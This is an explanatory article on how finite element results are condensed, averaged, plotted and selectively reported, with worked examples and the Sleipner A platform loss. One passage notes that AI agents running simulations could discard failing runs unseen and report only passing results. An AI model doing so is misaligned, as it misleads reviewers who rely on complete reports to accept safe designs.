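# Selective post-processing and reporting of simulation results in engineering design

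## From solver output to engineering report

Engineers use computer simulation to judge whether a design will carry its loads before anyone builds it. A single run can produce hundreds of thousands of numbers, and a report has room for perhaps a few dozen, so someone has to choose what to average, plot and leave out. Most of these choices are routine, but some can make an unsafe design look safe even when every reported number is correct. Selective reporting means presenting real results while leaving out others that would change the reviewer's decision. The reviewer is whoever must accept or reject the analysis, such as a certification body, a client's engineer or a manager. The analysis may come from a person or from an AI system that operates the software by itself.

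### From loads to stresses

Most structural simulation uses the finite element method. The analyst divides the part into many small pieces of simple shape, the elements, which meet at points called nodes. ISO (2026), in the draft standard ISO/DIS 6023 on documenting such analyses, defines the mesh as the set of elements and nodes together. In a solid part each node can move in three directions, and these movements, the displacements, are what the solver looks for first. It gathers the stiffness of all the elements into one large matrix $K$ and solves

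$$K u = f$$

where $f$ holds the forces on the nodes and $u$ the unknown displacements. Supports enter as displacements that the analyst fixes in advance, usually at zero.

Stress comes second, out of the displacements. For a simple bar element of length $L$ whose ends move by $u_1$ and $u_2$, the stress is

$$\sigma = E\,\frac{u_2 - u_1}{L}$$

with $E$ the stiffness of the material. Take a titanium alloy with $E$ = 113.8 GPa and an element 2 mm long. If the element stretches by 0.012 mm, the stress in it is 683 MPa. If the next element along stretches by 0.016 mm, the stress there is 910 MPa. The two elements share a node, which has one displacement and two stresses. LUSAS's *Finite Element Equilibrium*, a support note from a software maker, gives the general rule: displacements run continuously through the mesh, while stresses depend on their derivatives and jump from one element to the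 next, less so as the mesh gets finer. The most accurate places to read stress are the integration points inside each element, and the nodes are the worst. Plots usually show stress at the nodes all the same, so the software has to extrapolate and average to get it there.

Stress at a point in a solid has six components. For ductile metals engineers usually fold them into one number, the von Mises stress. Written with the three principal stresses (the perpendicular pulls or pushes to which any state of stress reduces), it is

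$$\sigma_{vM} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2 + (\sigma_2-\sigma_3)^2 + (\sigma_3-\sigma_1)^2\right]}$$

The metal starts to deform permanently at roughly the point where this number reaches the yield stress. The analyst therefore compares the largest von Mises stress in the part with an allowable value, which is the yield stress or some fraction of it. The formula has no sign, so a bar in tension at 500 MPa and a bar in compression at 500 MPa give the same answer, although only the second can buckle. Abbey (2013), in *FEA for Managers and Reviewers*, puts reports that show nothing except global von Mises plots on his list of things that should never reach review. (Abbey is an analyst who trains engineers for NAFEMS, a simulation association.)

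### One bracket, link by link

In 2013 General Electric and the design site GrabCAD ran a competition for the lightest jet engine bracket that would stay below the yield stress of a titanium alloy under four load cases. In *SimJEB*, Whalen, Beyene and Mueller (2021) analysed the entries with commercial software and published the files, which makes the chain from model to result unusually easy to follow. Model 0 has a geometry file (0.stp), a finite element model (0.fem) and a table of results (0.csv).

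The finite element model is the input file, which holds the mesh (tetrahedra of about 2 mm), the material, the four loads and the supports. Whalen and colleagues replaced each bolt with a spider of rigid links that meet at one fixed point, so the model already leaves out the real bolt and its flexibility. A reader of the file can see what the analysts assumed, but not why they assumed it or what else they tried. Such assumptions affect the results. Yoo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepJEB++*, solved the same brackets with the bolt holes fully clamped, and attributed part of the remaining disagreement in the displacements to that change.

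The solver reads the input file and writes a result file and a text log of settings, warnings and errors. Of the 411 brackets that Whalen and colleagues meshed, 381 ran successfully. The most common cause of failure was the solver's check on element quality, which an analyst would learn from the log. The published dataset doesn't include the logs, so it also lacks any warnings from runs that finished.

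Post-processing starts from the result file, which is the solver's raw output. Whalen and colleagues kept five values per node for each load case: displacement in three directions, its magnitude, and the von Mises stress. This reduces six stress components at the integration points to one value at each node, and discards the sign and direction of the stress and the jumps between elements. The remaining data are still large. One bracket that Yoo and colleagues compared node by node has 13,204 nodes, so twenty values per node come to about 264,000 numbers.

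A contour plot made from the results shows one load case from one side on one colour scale, and normally only the outer surface. As Whalen and colleagues note, the highest stress can lie inside the part, so the plot may leave it out even if nobody meant to hide it.

For a representative bracket under the vertical load of 35.6 kN, Yoo and colleagues report a 95th-percentile stress of 716 MPa. The alloy yields at 903 MPa, which is 1.26 times that value, but about 5% of the nodes have higher stresses. Yoo and colleagues used the percentile because they were building a dataset for machine learning, and the sharp edges of computer-generated shapes produce false peaks that would obscure the true pattern. They also warn that the plotted values depend on the mesh. If an engineer copies 716 MPa into a certification report without the words "95th percentile", readers will take it for the maximum stress,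 which is the quantity that the competition's rule limits.

### Why the reviewer gets the last link

Custom explains much of the selectivity in engineering reports. The ISO draft asks for "typical" diagrams without extraneous information, which is sensible advice for readability but leaves the author to decide what is typical. The final model goes into a managed archive in a state that still opens and runs. Berkeley Lab's *Finite Element Analysis Report Guidelines for the ALS Mechanical Engineering Group* set out a similar structure, with text and pictures covering the parts, mesh, loads and results. Haider (2024) reviewed published analyses in *Enhancing Transparency and Reproducibility in Finite Element Analysis through Comprehensive Reporting Parameters* and found that many give too little detail for anyone to reproduce them.

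Abbey recommends that reviewers ask for the analysis files, but reports that certification bodies have sometimes resisted because they could not run them. He responds that the person who built the model does not know the reviewer cannot run it, and that the reviewer can hire someone else to do so. A model's owner may also refuse to share it on intellectual property grounds, an issue Abbey would settle in the contract. He adds that supplying models to aerospace companies that insisted on copies "really sharpened my game".

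AI agents (language models that call software tools and act on the results) now cover most of this chain. *VFEAgent* (Zhang, Lao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from an engineering drawing, writes a script for the commercial solver Abaqus, runs it and processes the output. If a run fails, the system rewrites the script and tries again, then returns the script and result that worked. *CAX-Agent* (2026) presents a similar tool that works with another commercial solver and produces the finished images. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026) covers MASSE, a system of nine agents that handles modelling, analysis, verification and the final safety assessment. Such systems can also run many simulations, and *PDE-Agents* (2026) bases its quality figures on 1,369 runs.

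In an engineering office, several people usually work on an analysis, and one of them may remember the version that failed. When one system writes the input files, starts the runs and drafts the report, a discarded attempt takes a few minutes of computing and perhaps no one sees it. A completed run also doesn't prove much about whether the model is correct. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, every script ran to completion, but the system scored only 0.60 at detecting boundary conditions (the supports and loads) in the drawings. However, software can keep a complete record of its runs far more easily than a busy engineer can, and Zhang and colleagues' system already stores each task's output in a separate folder. Whether the reviewer receives that record depends on how people set up the system.

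### Condensation, error, selective reporting, fabrication

Every report differs from the simulation runs behind it. How a reviewer describes the difference matters, because most omissions are not attempts to deceive.

Condensing simulation results is legitimate if it follows a rule that the report states or that engineers in the field take for granted, and if nothing left out would change the reviewer's decision. For example, showing one of four load cases is legitimate if the other three give lower stresses and the report lists their peak stresses in a table.

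Selective reporting also consists of real results. The difference lies in what is missing: something among the omitted results would have changed the decision.

Fabrication means presenting numbers or plots that no run of the stated model produced. A genuine plot from last month's model, which had a thicker flange, is therefore fabrication if the report presents it as a plot of the current model.

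Honest error is a mismatch that the author did not know about and had not chosen to risk. Abbey describes a common cause, in which the analyst enters a "dummy" material to get the model running, forgets to replace it, and finds out when writing the report, or never.

American rules on research misconduct use closely related terms. The Office of Research Integrity defines fabrication as making up data or results, and falsification as manipulating the research or changing or omitting results "such that the research is not accurately represented in the research record". It excludes honest error and differences of opinion. These rules govern research under the US Public Health Service and do not apply to the design of a bracket, but they are useful here because they treat omitting results as seriously as altering them. According to Mondaq's *Research misconduct ORI issues final rule with modernized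 and streamlined regulations*, a finding of misconduct also requires that the conduct was intentional, knowing or reckless, where reckless means indifferent to a known risk. The US health department (HHS) proposed a definition of honest error but dropped it from the final rule, *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), after commenters complained that it made nothing clearer.

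Condensation, selective reporting and fabrication describe how a report relates to the runs, so anyone with all the runs could determine which of them applies. Honest error is harder to identify because it describes how a mismatch came about. The old flange plot looks the same whether the author forgot to replace it or hoped nobody would notice, so an oversight can produce a report that fits the description of fabrication.

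Altering results (falsification) and inventing them (fabrication) are also not always easy to distinguish, as Science Integrity Digest's *What is research misconduct?* (2019) notes. If an analyst paints over a red patch on a real contour plot, most of the picture is genuine, but it is still fabrication under the definition above because no run produced that picture.

"Would change the reviewer's decision" also needs a working rule, because the report's author applies it first. A reasonable rule is that an omitted result that breaks the acceptance limit counts as decision-changing unless the report mentions it and explains why it does not matter. A reviewer who found such a result would at least decide to withhold approval and ask about it.

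### Four hard cases

*An analyst excludes the infinite stress at a sharp corner and says so.* The equations of elasticity give an infinite stress, called a singularity, at a perfectly sharp inner corner. The computer always returns a finite number, which depends on the size of the elements. In an example from COMSOL's *Singularities in Finite Element Models*, the peak at the corner varies by a factor of two over five meshes, while the stress along a line 0.05 m away hardly changes. Printing the peak would therefore not make the report more honest. *On the Detection of Stress Singularities in Finite Element Analysis* calls it critical not to accept such finite values as valid. Reading the stress a short distance from the corner is accepted practice, and COMSOL's *How to Identify and Resolve Singularities in the Model when Meshing* suggests a distance of two to three elements.

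Leaving out the peak therefore counts as condensation, under some conditions. The analyst should show that the peak is a singularity. SolidWorks' *Assessing Stress Hot Spots* explains that as the mesh is refined, a singular stress keeps rising while a genuine concentration settles at a finite value. If the stress settles, the analyst can no longer justify leaving it out as a singularity. ESRD's *Why worry about singularities?* adds that errors from a singular point can spread into the region the engineer cares about, so results there may be wrong even if the region is far from that point. The real part also has a small radius at that corner, where the stress is finite but may be high, and excluding the singular value leaves that stress unknown. A reviewer who has been told about the exclusion can ask for a second model that includes the radius.

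Another analyst makes the same exclusion without disclosing it, and the numbers in the two reports are identical. Under the working rule this is selective reporting, because the report omits a stress above the limit without explanation. That classification seems right even if the corner is harmless, though one might then call the omission sloppy condensation. The reviewer has no chance to ask about the radius. Worse, they can't distinguish an undisclosed exclusion around a singularity from one around a real overstress.

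Leaving a run that crashed on a typing error out of the report is condensation, because the run produced no result to withhold and a report that listed every missing comma would be unreadable. But engineers use the word "crash" for many different events. A misspelt material name has no bearing on how the bracket performs, but when a nonlinear run stops because the solver can no longer find an equilibrium, the structure may have collapsed. Leaving that out could be selective reporting of the most serious kind. An outsider needs the log to tell the two apart. Counting failures by cause takes little effort, and Yoo and colleagues do it for a far larger batch. Of their 22,367 generated meshes, 17,391 solved, and they list separately those that timed out and those that lacked a recognisable set of bolt holes.

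If five meshes fail the limit and the report shows only the sixth, which passes, that is selective reporting, even though every number in the report is real and the input file matches it. The analyst may still have a decent argument for the sixth mesh. Haider observes that models usually go through refinement once the first results arrive, and describes the standard procedure, in which the analyst refines the mesh until the main result changes by less than 5 per cent and then uses that mesh. In a hypothetical series of meshes, from coarse to fine, the peak stresses in a bracket are 980, 940, 918, 908, 904 and 902 MPa, against a limit of 903. The series is settling, and the last value is the best estimate. A reviewer who sees all six values will accept that, and will also notice that the bracket passes by about a tenth of a per cent, which is less than the change from the fifth mesh to the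 sixth. A reviewer who sees only "902, passes" can't tell that the series was settling or that the margin is smaller than the last change.

If the sixth mesh is instead the coarsest, the pass is meaningless. Larger elements give lower peak stresses at a sharp corner, so an analyst who keeps coarsening the mesh will eventually get a result under the limit. The passing result looks the same in both cases when it is reported alone, and the reviewer can distinguish them only by seeing the other five results.

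Changing a model until it gives a better answer can be legitimate. In Haider's example, the peak stress in an aircraft wing rib was 388 MPa with rigid supports and 323 MPa with elastic ones. The alloy yields at 427 MPa. Haider reports both stresses and argues that the elastic supports better represent the surrounding wing, so a reader who disagrees can see how much of the margin depends on that argument.

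### What the files can show

Suppose the result file has a peak of 971 MPa and the report has 791. Somebody may have swapped two digits while typing, or may have wanted a number below 903, and the two files would be the same in either case. With the sixth mesh, there isn't even a mismatch. The reviewer receives the input files of the passing run, running them again gives the passing number, and the other five runs may leave no trace outside the analyst's own disk. Abbey writes that he has seen reports that made him question what model could have produced them. He suspected a mismatch, but would need the model to investigate further.

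An author's intent sometimes becomes clear later, through e-mails or a colleague's testimony, but a reviewer with a deadline has neither. For an AI agent, it is not even settled what "knowing" or "indifferent" would mean. Questions about the mismatch between the report and the results are easier to answer. Does the number in the report appear in the result file? Does any stress above the limit lie outside the plotted region? How many runs did the project start, and what happened to those the report omits? With these questions, the reviewer can catch both swapped digits and invented figures, and in either case has to withhold approval until someone supplies the right number. The author's motives matter later, when someone decides how much of that author's other work to recheck.

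## Averaging stress across elements

In nodal averaging, software gives each node the mean of the stresses that the surrounding elements produce at it. This mean may not match the stress in any element, so a reviewer may not find the report's peak stress in the result file, even if nobody made a mistake. Averaging frequently improves the estimate, but it can also bring a stress from above the limit to below it. Software often averages this way, and may do so by default, so the analyst may never have decided on it.

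### From integration points to a nodal value

The solver first calculates stress at the integration points. A flat four-sided element typically has four, in a two-by-two grid slightly in from the corners. The software then extrapolates these stresses to the nodes, as described in *Stress in 2D elements*, a page in Oasys' software manual.

The extrapolation is simple. Measure position across the element from −1 at one edge to +1 at the other, so that the integration points lie at −0.577 and +0.577. If the stress is 200 MPa at the first and 240 MPa at the second, a straight line through them reaches

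$$220 + \frac{20}{0.577} \approx 255 \text{ MPa}$$

at the far edge. The value at the node is already higher than either stress that the solver computed. Some elements have only one integration point, at the centre. The software then has no slope to extend, and gives every corner the same stress.

This calculation is done separately for each element around a node, and the results differ, as they did for the two titanium bar elements in the previous section. True stress usually varies along a curve, but a simple element can only represent it as constant or nearly linear. Straight lines fitted to the curve in two neighbouring elements generally don't meet at the shared edge.

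Suppose four elements meet at a node and give 180, 200, 260 and 320 MPa there. The nodal average is

$$\frac{180 + 200 + 260 + 320}{4} = 240 \text{ MPa}$$

The averaged stress at the node is 240 MPa, which passes because it is 4 per cent below the 250 MPa limit. However, two of the four elements exceed the limit, the worse of them by 28 per cent. A reviewer cannot tell this if the report gives only "240 MPa, passes".

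The result also depends on whether the program averages the stresses before or after calculating von Mises stress. Ansys' *Understanding Averaged and Unaveraged Contour Results*, from the manual of a widely used commercial program, explains that the program normally averages the six stress components first and then applies the von Mises formula. If a node lies between two elements, one in tension at 100 MPa and the other in compression at 100 MPa along the same line, the components average to zero, so the von Mises stress at the node is zero. Calculating the von Mises stress in each element first and then averaging would give 100 MPa. Averaging the components first can never give a higher result than averaging the von Mises stresses, because stresses of opposite sign cancel before the formula removes the signs. So if the four values above are von Mises stresses, a program that averages components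 first will show at most 240 MPa.

### When the average is closer to the truth

There is a good mathematical argument for averaging. Suppose the true stress along a bar rises linearly, $\sigma(x) = a + bx$, and each element of length $h$ holds a single stress, equal to the true stress at its centre. At a node between two elements, the left element's value is too low by $bh/2$ and the right element's is too high by the same amount, so their average is exact. If the true stress follows a gentle curve, the average is no longer exact, but its error shrinks in proportion to $h^2$, whereas the error in either element's value shrinks only in proportion to $h$.

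By this argument, the 320 MPa in the example may be the misleading number. It may be the stress at a point half an element further along, with the stress at the node nearer 240 MPa.

NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), a worked challenge for practising engineers, confirms the effect for a concrete wall whose exact solution is known. With 32 elements along each edge of the model, the bending moment from averaged stresses was within 5 per cent of the exact value, while the moment from the stresses on one side of the same cut was still 20 per cent off. A reviewer who insisted on the highest unaveraged value everywhere would reject some sound designs.

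However, the cancellation depends on the two elements being the same size. If their lengths are $h_1$ on the low-stress side and $h_2$ on the high-stress side, the average differs from the true value by $b(h_2 - h_1)/4$. Analysts usually make elements smaller towards a peak, so $h_2$ is smaller than $h_1$ and the average is too low. The cancellation also needs an element on each side. At the surface of a part, where bending stress is highest, there is no element beyond the last one to balance its error. Averaging along the surface does not help, since the stresses in all the elements there may be too low for the same reason.

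A coarse mesh weakens the argument further, because the stress may not rise steadily across two large elements. The four values in the example differ by more than half their average. On a mesh like that, 240 MPa could be close to the true stress, but the analyst can't justify that claim without refining the mesh.

### Where the true stress jumps

The argument also assumes that the true stress is continuous at the node, and in many real structures it isn't.

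When a steel plate and an aluminium plate are bonded and stretched together, both metals have the same strain along the joint. At a strain of 0.1 per cent, the steel, with a stiffness of 210 GPa, carries 210 MPa, while the aluminium, at 70 GPa, carries 70 MPa. The average is 140 MPa, which is not the stress in either metal, and a finer mesh will not change that. If the steel's limit were 180 MPa, the averaged stress would fall below it even though the steel had exceeded it.

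A change of thickness has a similar effect. A pull of 2,000 N per millimetre of width produces a stress of 100 MPa where a plate is 20 mm thick and 200 MPa where it thins to 10 mm. The average at the step is 150 MPa, which is 50 MPa too low for the thinner part, where the plate would break.

SCIA's *Interpolation of FEM results on 2D members*, a support note from a maker of structural design software, describes a floor plate resting on a line support. The shear force changes sign across the line. If it is +50 kN per metre on one side and −50 on the other, the support carries 100 kN per metre, but the averaged shear over it is zero. SCIA also rules out averaging between plates whose local axes point in different directions, because "the moment about x" then refers to two different moments. Its remedy is an option that averages only within one plate and only where the axes agree. As described,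 though, this option would presumably still average across a support line that crosses the middle of a single plate.

Stress has no finite value at a singular corner, so the average depends on the mesh as much as the element values do. The average is lower than the highest element value, but it is no more reliable.

### The jump as a measure of error

Differences in stress between elements at a shared node shrink as the mesh improves, so a large difference is a useful warning. SCIA advises users to look at the unaveraged plot, where large jumps in colour between neighbouring elements indicate that the mesh is too coarse. Ansys can plot the "nodal difference", which is the gap between the highest and lowest values at a node, and the "nodal fraction", which is that gap divided by the average. For the four elements above, these are 140 MPa and 0.58. Few reviewers would accept a margin of 4 per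 cent if the table showed the nodal fraction beside the 240 MPa.

In 1987 the engineers Olgierd Zienkiewicz and J. Z. Zhu turned this idea into an estimate of the error over a whole model. Call the stress that comes straight from the elements $\sigma_h$. Average it at the nodes and interpolate between them, and the result is a smooth stress field $\sigma^*$. Their estimator treats the smooth field as if it were the truth and measures how far the element stresses lie from it:

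$$\eta^2 = \int_V (\sigma^* - \sigma_h)^{T} D^{-1} (\sigma^* - \sigma_h)\, dV$$

Here $V$ is the volume of the model and $D$ is the matrix that converts strain into stress. Including $D^{-1}$ gives the integral the units of energy, so that all the stress components add up to one number. Engineers usually compare it with the energy in the model itself:

$$\eta_{rel} = \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{U^2 + \eta^2}}, \qquad U^2 = \int_V \sigma_h^{T} D^{-1} \sigma_h \, dV$$

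The two titanium bar elements had stresses of 683 and 910 MPa. Their shared node gets the average, 797 MPa, and the outer ends keep the stress of the only element they belong to. In each element the gap between smooth and raw stress then grows from zero at the outer end to about 114 MPa at the shared node. The mean square of such a gap is $114^2/3$. Stiffness and cross-section cancel, which leaves

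$$\eta_{rel} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 114^2/3}{683^2 + 910^2}} \approx 0.08$$

The estimated error is 8 per cent for the whole bar, although the jump at the node is 28 per cent of the average there. The difference can be much greater in a large model, because one badly meshed corner contributes little to an integral over the entire part. An estimated error of 3 per cent in a report may therefore be correct but provide no evidence about the peak stress, so a reviewer needs the estimate for the elements around the peak.

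The estimator also has the weaknesses of the average. Smoothing the stress across a joint between steel and aluminium produces an estimated error where the raw stresses may be right. If the stresses are wrong in every element, for instance because the load is half of what it should be, they can still agree closely, and the estimated error will be small because the estimator measures only how well the mesh follows the stress in the model, not whether the model is correct.

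### What the software shows by default

Ansys Mechanical displays averaged stresses by default. It does not average across separate bodies unless the user switches that on, so stresses in steel and aluminium are not averaged together at a joint if the analyst modelled the two as separate bodies and left that setting off. Ansys recommends against averaging strains across a joint between different materials. SCIA's program can display one value at the centre of each element, unaveraged values at the nodes, averaged values, or values averaged within one plate.

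Averaged plots have practical advantages. Ansys warns that unaveraged plots take longer to draw and sometimes look like a checkerboard. Unaveraged plots are also harder to read in a printed report.

An example in the Ansys manual shows how much default averaging can reduce the peak stress. Three line elements lie end to end. The middle one has a stress of 100 at one end and 80 at the other, and the stresses in its neighbours are close to zero. After averaging, those two nodes show 50 and 41.5. The node at the middle of the element still shows 90, because for line elements the program calculates that value from the unaveraged ends. For solid elements it uses the averaged corners unless the user changes the setting. The same numbers would then give about 46 at the middle node, and the highest displayed stress would be 50, although the solver calculated 100.

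SCIA suggests comparing the four displays and refining the mesh if they differ a lot. The analyst can compare them in a few clicks, but someone who has only the report can't. A reviewer who reruns the delivered model may first have to find out which display the report used.

### Adding stresses up into forces

Designers of concrete structures seldom compare a peak stress with a yield stress. They need to know how much steel to put in a wall, and for that they use the stress resultants, which are the forces and the moment acting on a cut through it. For a wall of thickness $t$, with $y$ measured from its middle, direct stress $\sigma$ and shear stress $\tau$, these are

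$$N = \int_{-t/2}^{t/2} \sigma\, dy, \qquad V = \int_{-t/2}^{t/2} \tau\, dy, \qquad M = \int_{-t/2}^{t/2} \sigma\, y\, dy$$

for each metre of wall. $N$ is the axial force, $V$ the shear force and $M$ the bending moment. One way to obtain them is to take the averaged nodal stresses along the cut, join them with straight lines and integrate. This is stress linearisation, which comes from the pressure vessel industry.

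Nodal averaging can understate the bending moment in a coarsely meshed wall. In a wall of thickness $t$ in pure bending, the true stress varies linearly from $+s$ on one face to $-s$ on the other, which gives a moment of $st^2/6$ per unit width. If the wall has only two elements through its thickness, and each holds a single stress equal to the true stress at its centre, the two stresses are $+s/2$ and $-s/2$. The moment is then $st^2/8$, or 75 per cent of the true value, and this loss comes from the mesh. Nodal averaging gives $+s/2$ on one face, zero in the middle and $-s/2$ on the other face, which reduces the moment to $st^2/12$, or 50 per cent of the true value. The solver output is the same in both calculations, so post-processing removed a third of the moment in that output.

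The wall in the NAFEMS challenge comes from an offshore platform. Seawater fills the triangular gaps, called tricells, between the platform's packed round concrete cells and presses on the tricell walls. NAFEMS applies a pressure of 1 N/m² and asks for the resultants at the end of one wall, where it joins the thick corner. The published values correspond to a wall 5 m long and 0.55 m thick.

The shear at that point can be calculated by hand. One metre of wall height receives 5 N in total, and by symmetry each end takes half, 2.5 N. The moment depends on how much the corner rotates. If the corner were rigid, the moment would be $1 \times 5^2/12 = 2.083$ Nm. The real corner rotates slightly, so this is a safe upper bound. The converged computer model gave about seven-eighths of this value.

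Stress linearisation did much worse. NAFEMS first tried it on the wall alone, at a sample section away from the corner, with a mesh of two elements along each edge. It gave a moment of 0.087 Nm, about a third of the exact value of 0.260 Nm. According to NAFEMS, this is because the stresses in ordinary finite elements only roughly balance the applied load, and the balance is very rough on a coarse mesh.

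In the full model the cut runs through a singular corner. An engineer can linearise the stresses just to the left of the cut, just to the right of it, or on the cut itself with both sides averaged. On coarse meshes the shear from the left had the wrong sign. On the finest mesh the three answers still differed by up to 0.47 N, for a true shear of 2.5 N. The average, which had been the best of the three in the wall alone, was no longer good enough, and only the axial force and the shear from the right-hand side were acceptable. NAFEMS could tell which values were acceptable because it knew the exact answer. Without that answer, an analyst has three candidates, and one who wants a lower shear can get it by choosing another side. The report wouldn't show which was chosen, since "shear force from stress linearisation" describes all three.

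Two other methods did better. One is to add up the forces that the elements exert on the nodes along the cut. The solver also calculates these forces, and they balance the load exactly. This method gave a shear of 2.5 N on every mesh, however coarse, and NAFEMS recommends it. However, some programs report only the net force at each node. The applied load and the shear can cancel in that net force, which makes the shear difficult to recover.

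The second method uses the stress at the integration point directly. In a rectangular element with one integration point, under this load, that stress happens to equal the average shear stress across the wall. In the coarsest model it was 2.2727 N/m² a quarter of the way along. Shear is zero at mid-length and increases linearly, so it must be twice as much at the end, 4.5454 N/m². Multiplying by the thickness of 0.55 m gives 2.5 N again. NAFEMS calls this a "happy coincidence", and it does not hold when the element shape changes. On a mesh of skewed elements, which NAFEMS based on one from a real design, the same stress was 48 per cent in error at its own position and 62 per cent in error if used as the shear at the end of the wall.

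### The loss of Sleipner A

On 23 August 1991, the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform sank in the Gandsfjord, near Stavanger, Norway. The builder, Norwegian Contractors, had lowered it deep into the water to prepare for fitting the deck. In *Sleipner A GBS*, a history published by the Norwegian Petroleum Museum, Lindberg describes a loud bang at 05.49 and then a leak far too large for the pumps. The base sank about 18 minutes later, after all 22 people on board had got off unhurt.

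The wall of a tricell failed. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, put the pressure at failure at about 65 metres of water, although the wall should have carried 70 metres safely and 105 metres before breaking. They estimate the total economic loss at about $700 million.

Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) summarises the investigation by Statoil, the state oil company that had ordered the platform. The designers had divided the structure into 23,000 elements, and in the area that failed the calculated shear forces were only 53 per cent of the correct values. Statoil also found that the steel bars in the corners of the tricells could not handle the forces there, and that nobody had designed the joint separately from the adjoining walls. It concluded that the design would have been wrong even with the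 correct forces. The builder's own inquiry also blamed an underdesigned tricell and errors in the finite element analysis. Full-scale tests on eight sections confirmed the cause, according to Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018).

Accounts of the accident differ on how much the shear force was underestimated. The 53 per cent in Statoil's findings means that the calculated force was 47 per cent too low, and this figure is preferable because it comes from the investigation. NAFEMS, writing 25 years later, gives "some 45%", which looks like the same finding rounded. *Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004), a study of the design process based on the investigation reports and interviews with the engineers, gives "some 43 %" from a comparison with recalculations by the research institute SINTEF. All three shortfalls are percentages of the correct force, and any of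 them would make the true shear nearly twice the value the designers used. NAFEMS's 48 per cent for skewed elements is a separate result from a simplified flat model made in 2016, and its closeness to 47 doesn't show that the original error arose in the same way.

Statoil's published findings do not separate how much of the 47 per cent came from the mesh and how much from the later processing, and neither does Wackers, who worked from SINTEF's technical reports. Both steps had weaknesses. Late in the design, the engineers filled in the sharp corners of the tricells to shorten the walls, which reduced the number of elements along a wall from six to four. Wackers writes that, with hindsight, this reduction was an important factor in the underestimated shear. Some of the elements were also skewed, with corners 13 and 26 degrees away from a right angle. Another firm, Dr. techn. Olav Olsen, then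 used separate post-processing software to turn the output into quantities of steel. In *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident*, a SINTEF conference paper, Holand (1997) blames a serious inaccuracy in the finite element analysis, but also calls for "more robust calculation of stress resultants", which points to the post-processing.

The NAFEMS results suggest that mesh errors and post-processing errors may not be cleanly separable. In the flat model, the forces at the nodes gave the correct shear on every mesh, even the poor ones. The shear was wrong only when it was derived from stresses, and the size of the error depended on how coarse and skewed the elements were. If the same held for the much larger original model, neither the mesh nor the post-processing caused the error on its own. *Skew sensitivity of shell elements*, a benchmark in the documentation for the program Abaqus,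 finds that some elements lose accuracy as they become more skewed, but notes that the cause may be the extrapolation and averaging to the nodes rather than the elements themselves. *Design analysis and code checking of a large reinforced concrete structure* (1993), by engineers working on Draugen, another Norwegian concrete platform, treats the accuracy of adding stresses up into forces separately from the accuracy of extrapolating those forces to the critical sections.

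Several reviews missed the shear error. According to Wackers, the verification company Veritec had expressed concern about irregular elements, so the design team had two consultants check them. The consultants proposed corrections to other parts of the model but not to the tricells. A handbook the team used allowed angles up to 45 degrees, and an earlier platform had contained similar elements. The printed analysis report showed a selection of typical details and load cases, while most of the results went to the next firm only as data.

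That selection was condensation, as defined in the previous section, and a longer report would probably not have saved the platform, because the omitted pages would have contained the same wrong forces. The software made a more damaging selection when it checked several thousand locations under several hundred load cases and picked out the critical ones for engineers to examine by hand. Collins and colleagues explain that the global analysis underestimated the shear at the ends of the tricell walls, while the design rules overestimated the walls' resistance to it. The ends of those walls therefore never appeared on the list, and anyone who reviews a list of worst cases relies on the same numbers that produced it.

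A short calculation could have checked the shear without the mesh, the software or any view about averaging. At a depth of 65 metres, seawater pressure is about 0.65 MPa. For a wall with the dimensions in the NAFEMS problem, half the load on a 5 m span is about 1.6 MN of shear per metre of height, and 53 per cent of that is less than 0.9 MN. Statoil complained that the engineering had relied on the global analysis with few independent evaluations of its results.

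None of this was deception, because the designers did not know that the forces were wrong, and they showed the questionable elements to reviewers, who accepted them. Wackers reports that the police found no evidence of criminal negligence, and the later claims for damages were settled without any admission of liability. He also argues that there was "no error" at all, since the engineers broke no fixed rule and used sound judgement by the standards of the time. His argument is convincing about blame, but the finding of error still seems to stand, because a shear force that does not balance the water pressure is wrong under any standard, and engineers could have checked it with a slide rule in 1991.

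The engineers designed the replacement more or less that way. Correcting the computer routines would have taken too long, so they went back to the hand methods used for the first such platforms twenty years earlier. By the time new computer results arrived, they had designed the whole structure and the builders had finished most of it. Lindberg dates the start of gas production to 24 August 1993, two years and a day after the sinking.

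## Plotted sections, contour scales and output times

Nodal averaging changes the stress values. An analyst can also hide a stress above the limit without changing any values, by choosing what to plot, where to cut the model, how to colour the result and which output times to save.

### Sections, surfaces and hidden parts

Suppose a long round passage, 20 mm across, runs through a thick steel block, and a load stretches the block at right angles to the passage. Far from the passage the stress is 100 MPa, and the limit is 250 MPa. Elasticity theory gives the tension beside the passage, along a line through its centre perpendicular to the pull:

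$$\sigma(r) = S\left(1 + \frac{a^2}{2r^2} + \frac{3a^4}{2r^4}\right)$$

Here $S$ is the 100 MPa, $a$ is the radius of the passage and $r$ is the distance from its centre. At the wall the tension is 300 MPa, 20 per cent over the limit. It drops to 207 MPa at 2 mm into the metal and to 152 MPa at 5 mm.

No outside view shows this peak, so the analyst cuts the model open through the centre of the passage. A plane perpendicular to the pull shows the 300 MPa, but a plane that runs along both the pull and the passage shows no tension above 100 MPa, because the load goes around the hole and the metal in front of and behind it carries little. The caption "Section through the centre of the passage" would be accurate for either picture. If the analyst moves the second plane sideways, it shows the overstress only while it lies within a strip about 1.5 mm wide at the edge of the passage.

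For thin plates, analysts usually choose shell elements, which represent the plate as a surface and give stresses at its top face, middle and bottom face. If a plate of thickness $t$ carries a pull $N$ and a bending moment $M$ per unit width, the stress at the faces is

$$\sigma = \frac{N}{t} \pm \frac{6M}{t^2}$$

and the stress in the middle is just $N/t$. Take a plate 10 mm thick with a pull of 400 N per mm and a moment of 5,000 N·mm per mm. The top face is at 340 MPa in tension, the bottom face at 260 MPa in compression, and the middle at 40 MPa. With a limit of 250 MPa both faces fail, and a mid-surface plot shows a plate at 16 per cent of its limit.

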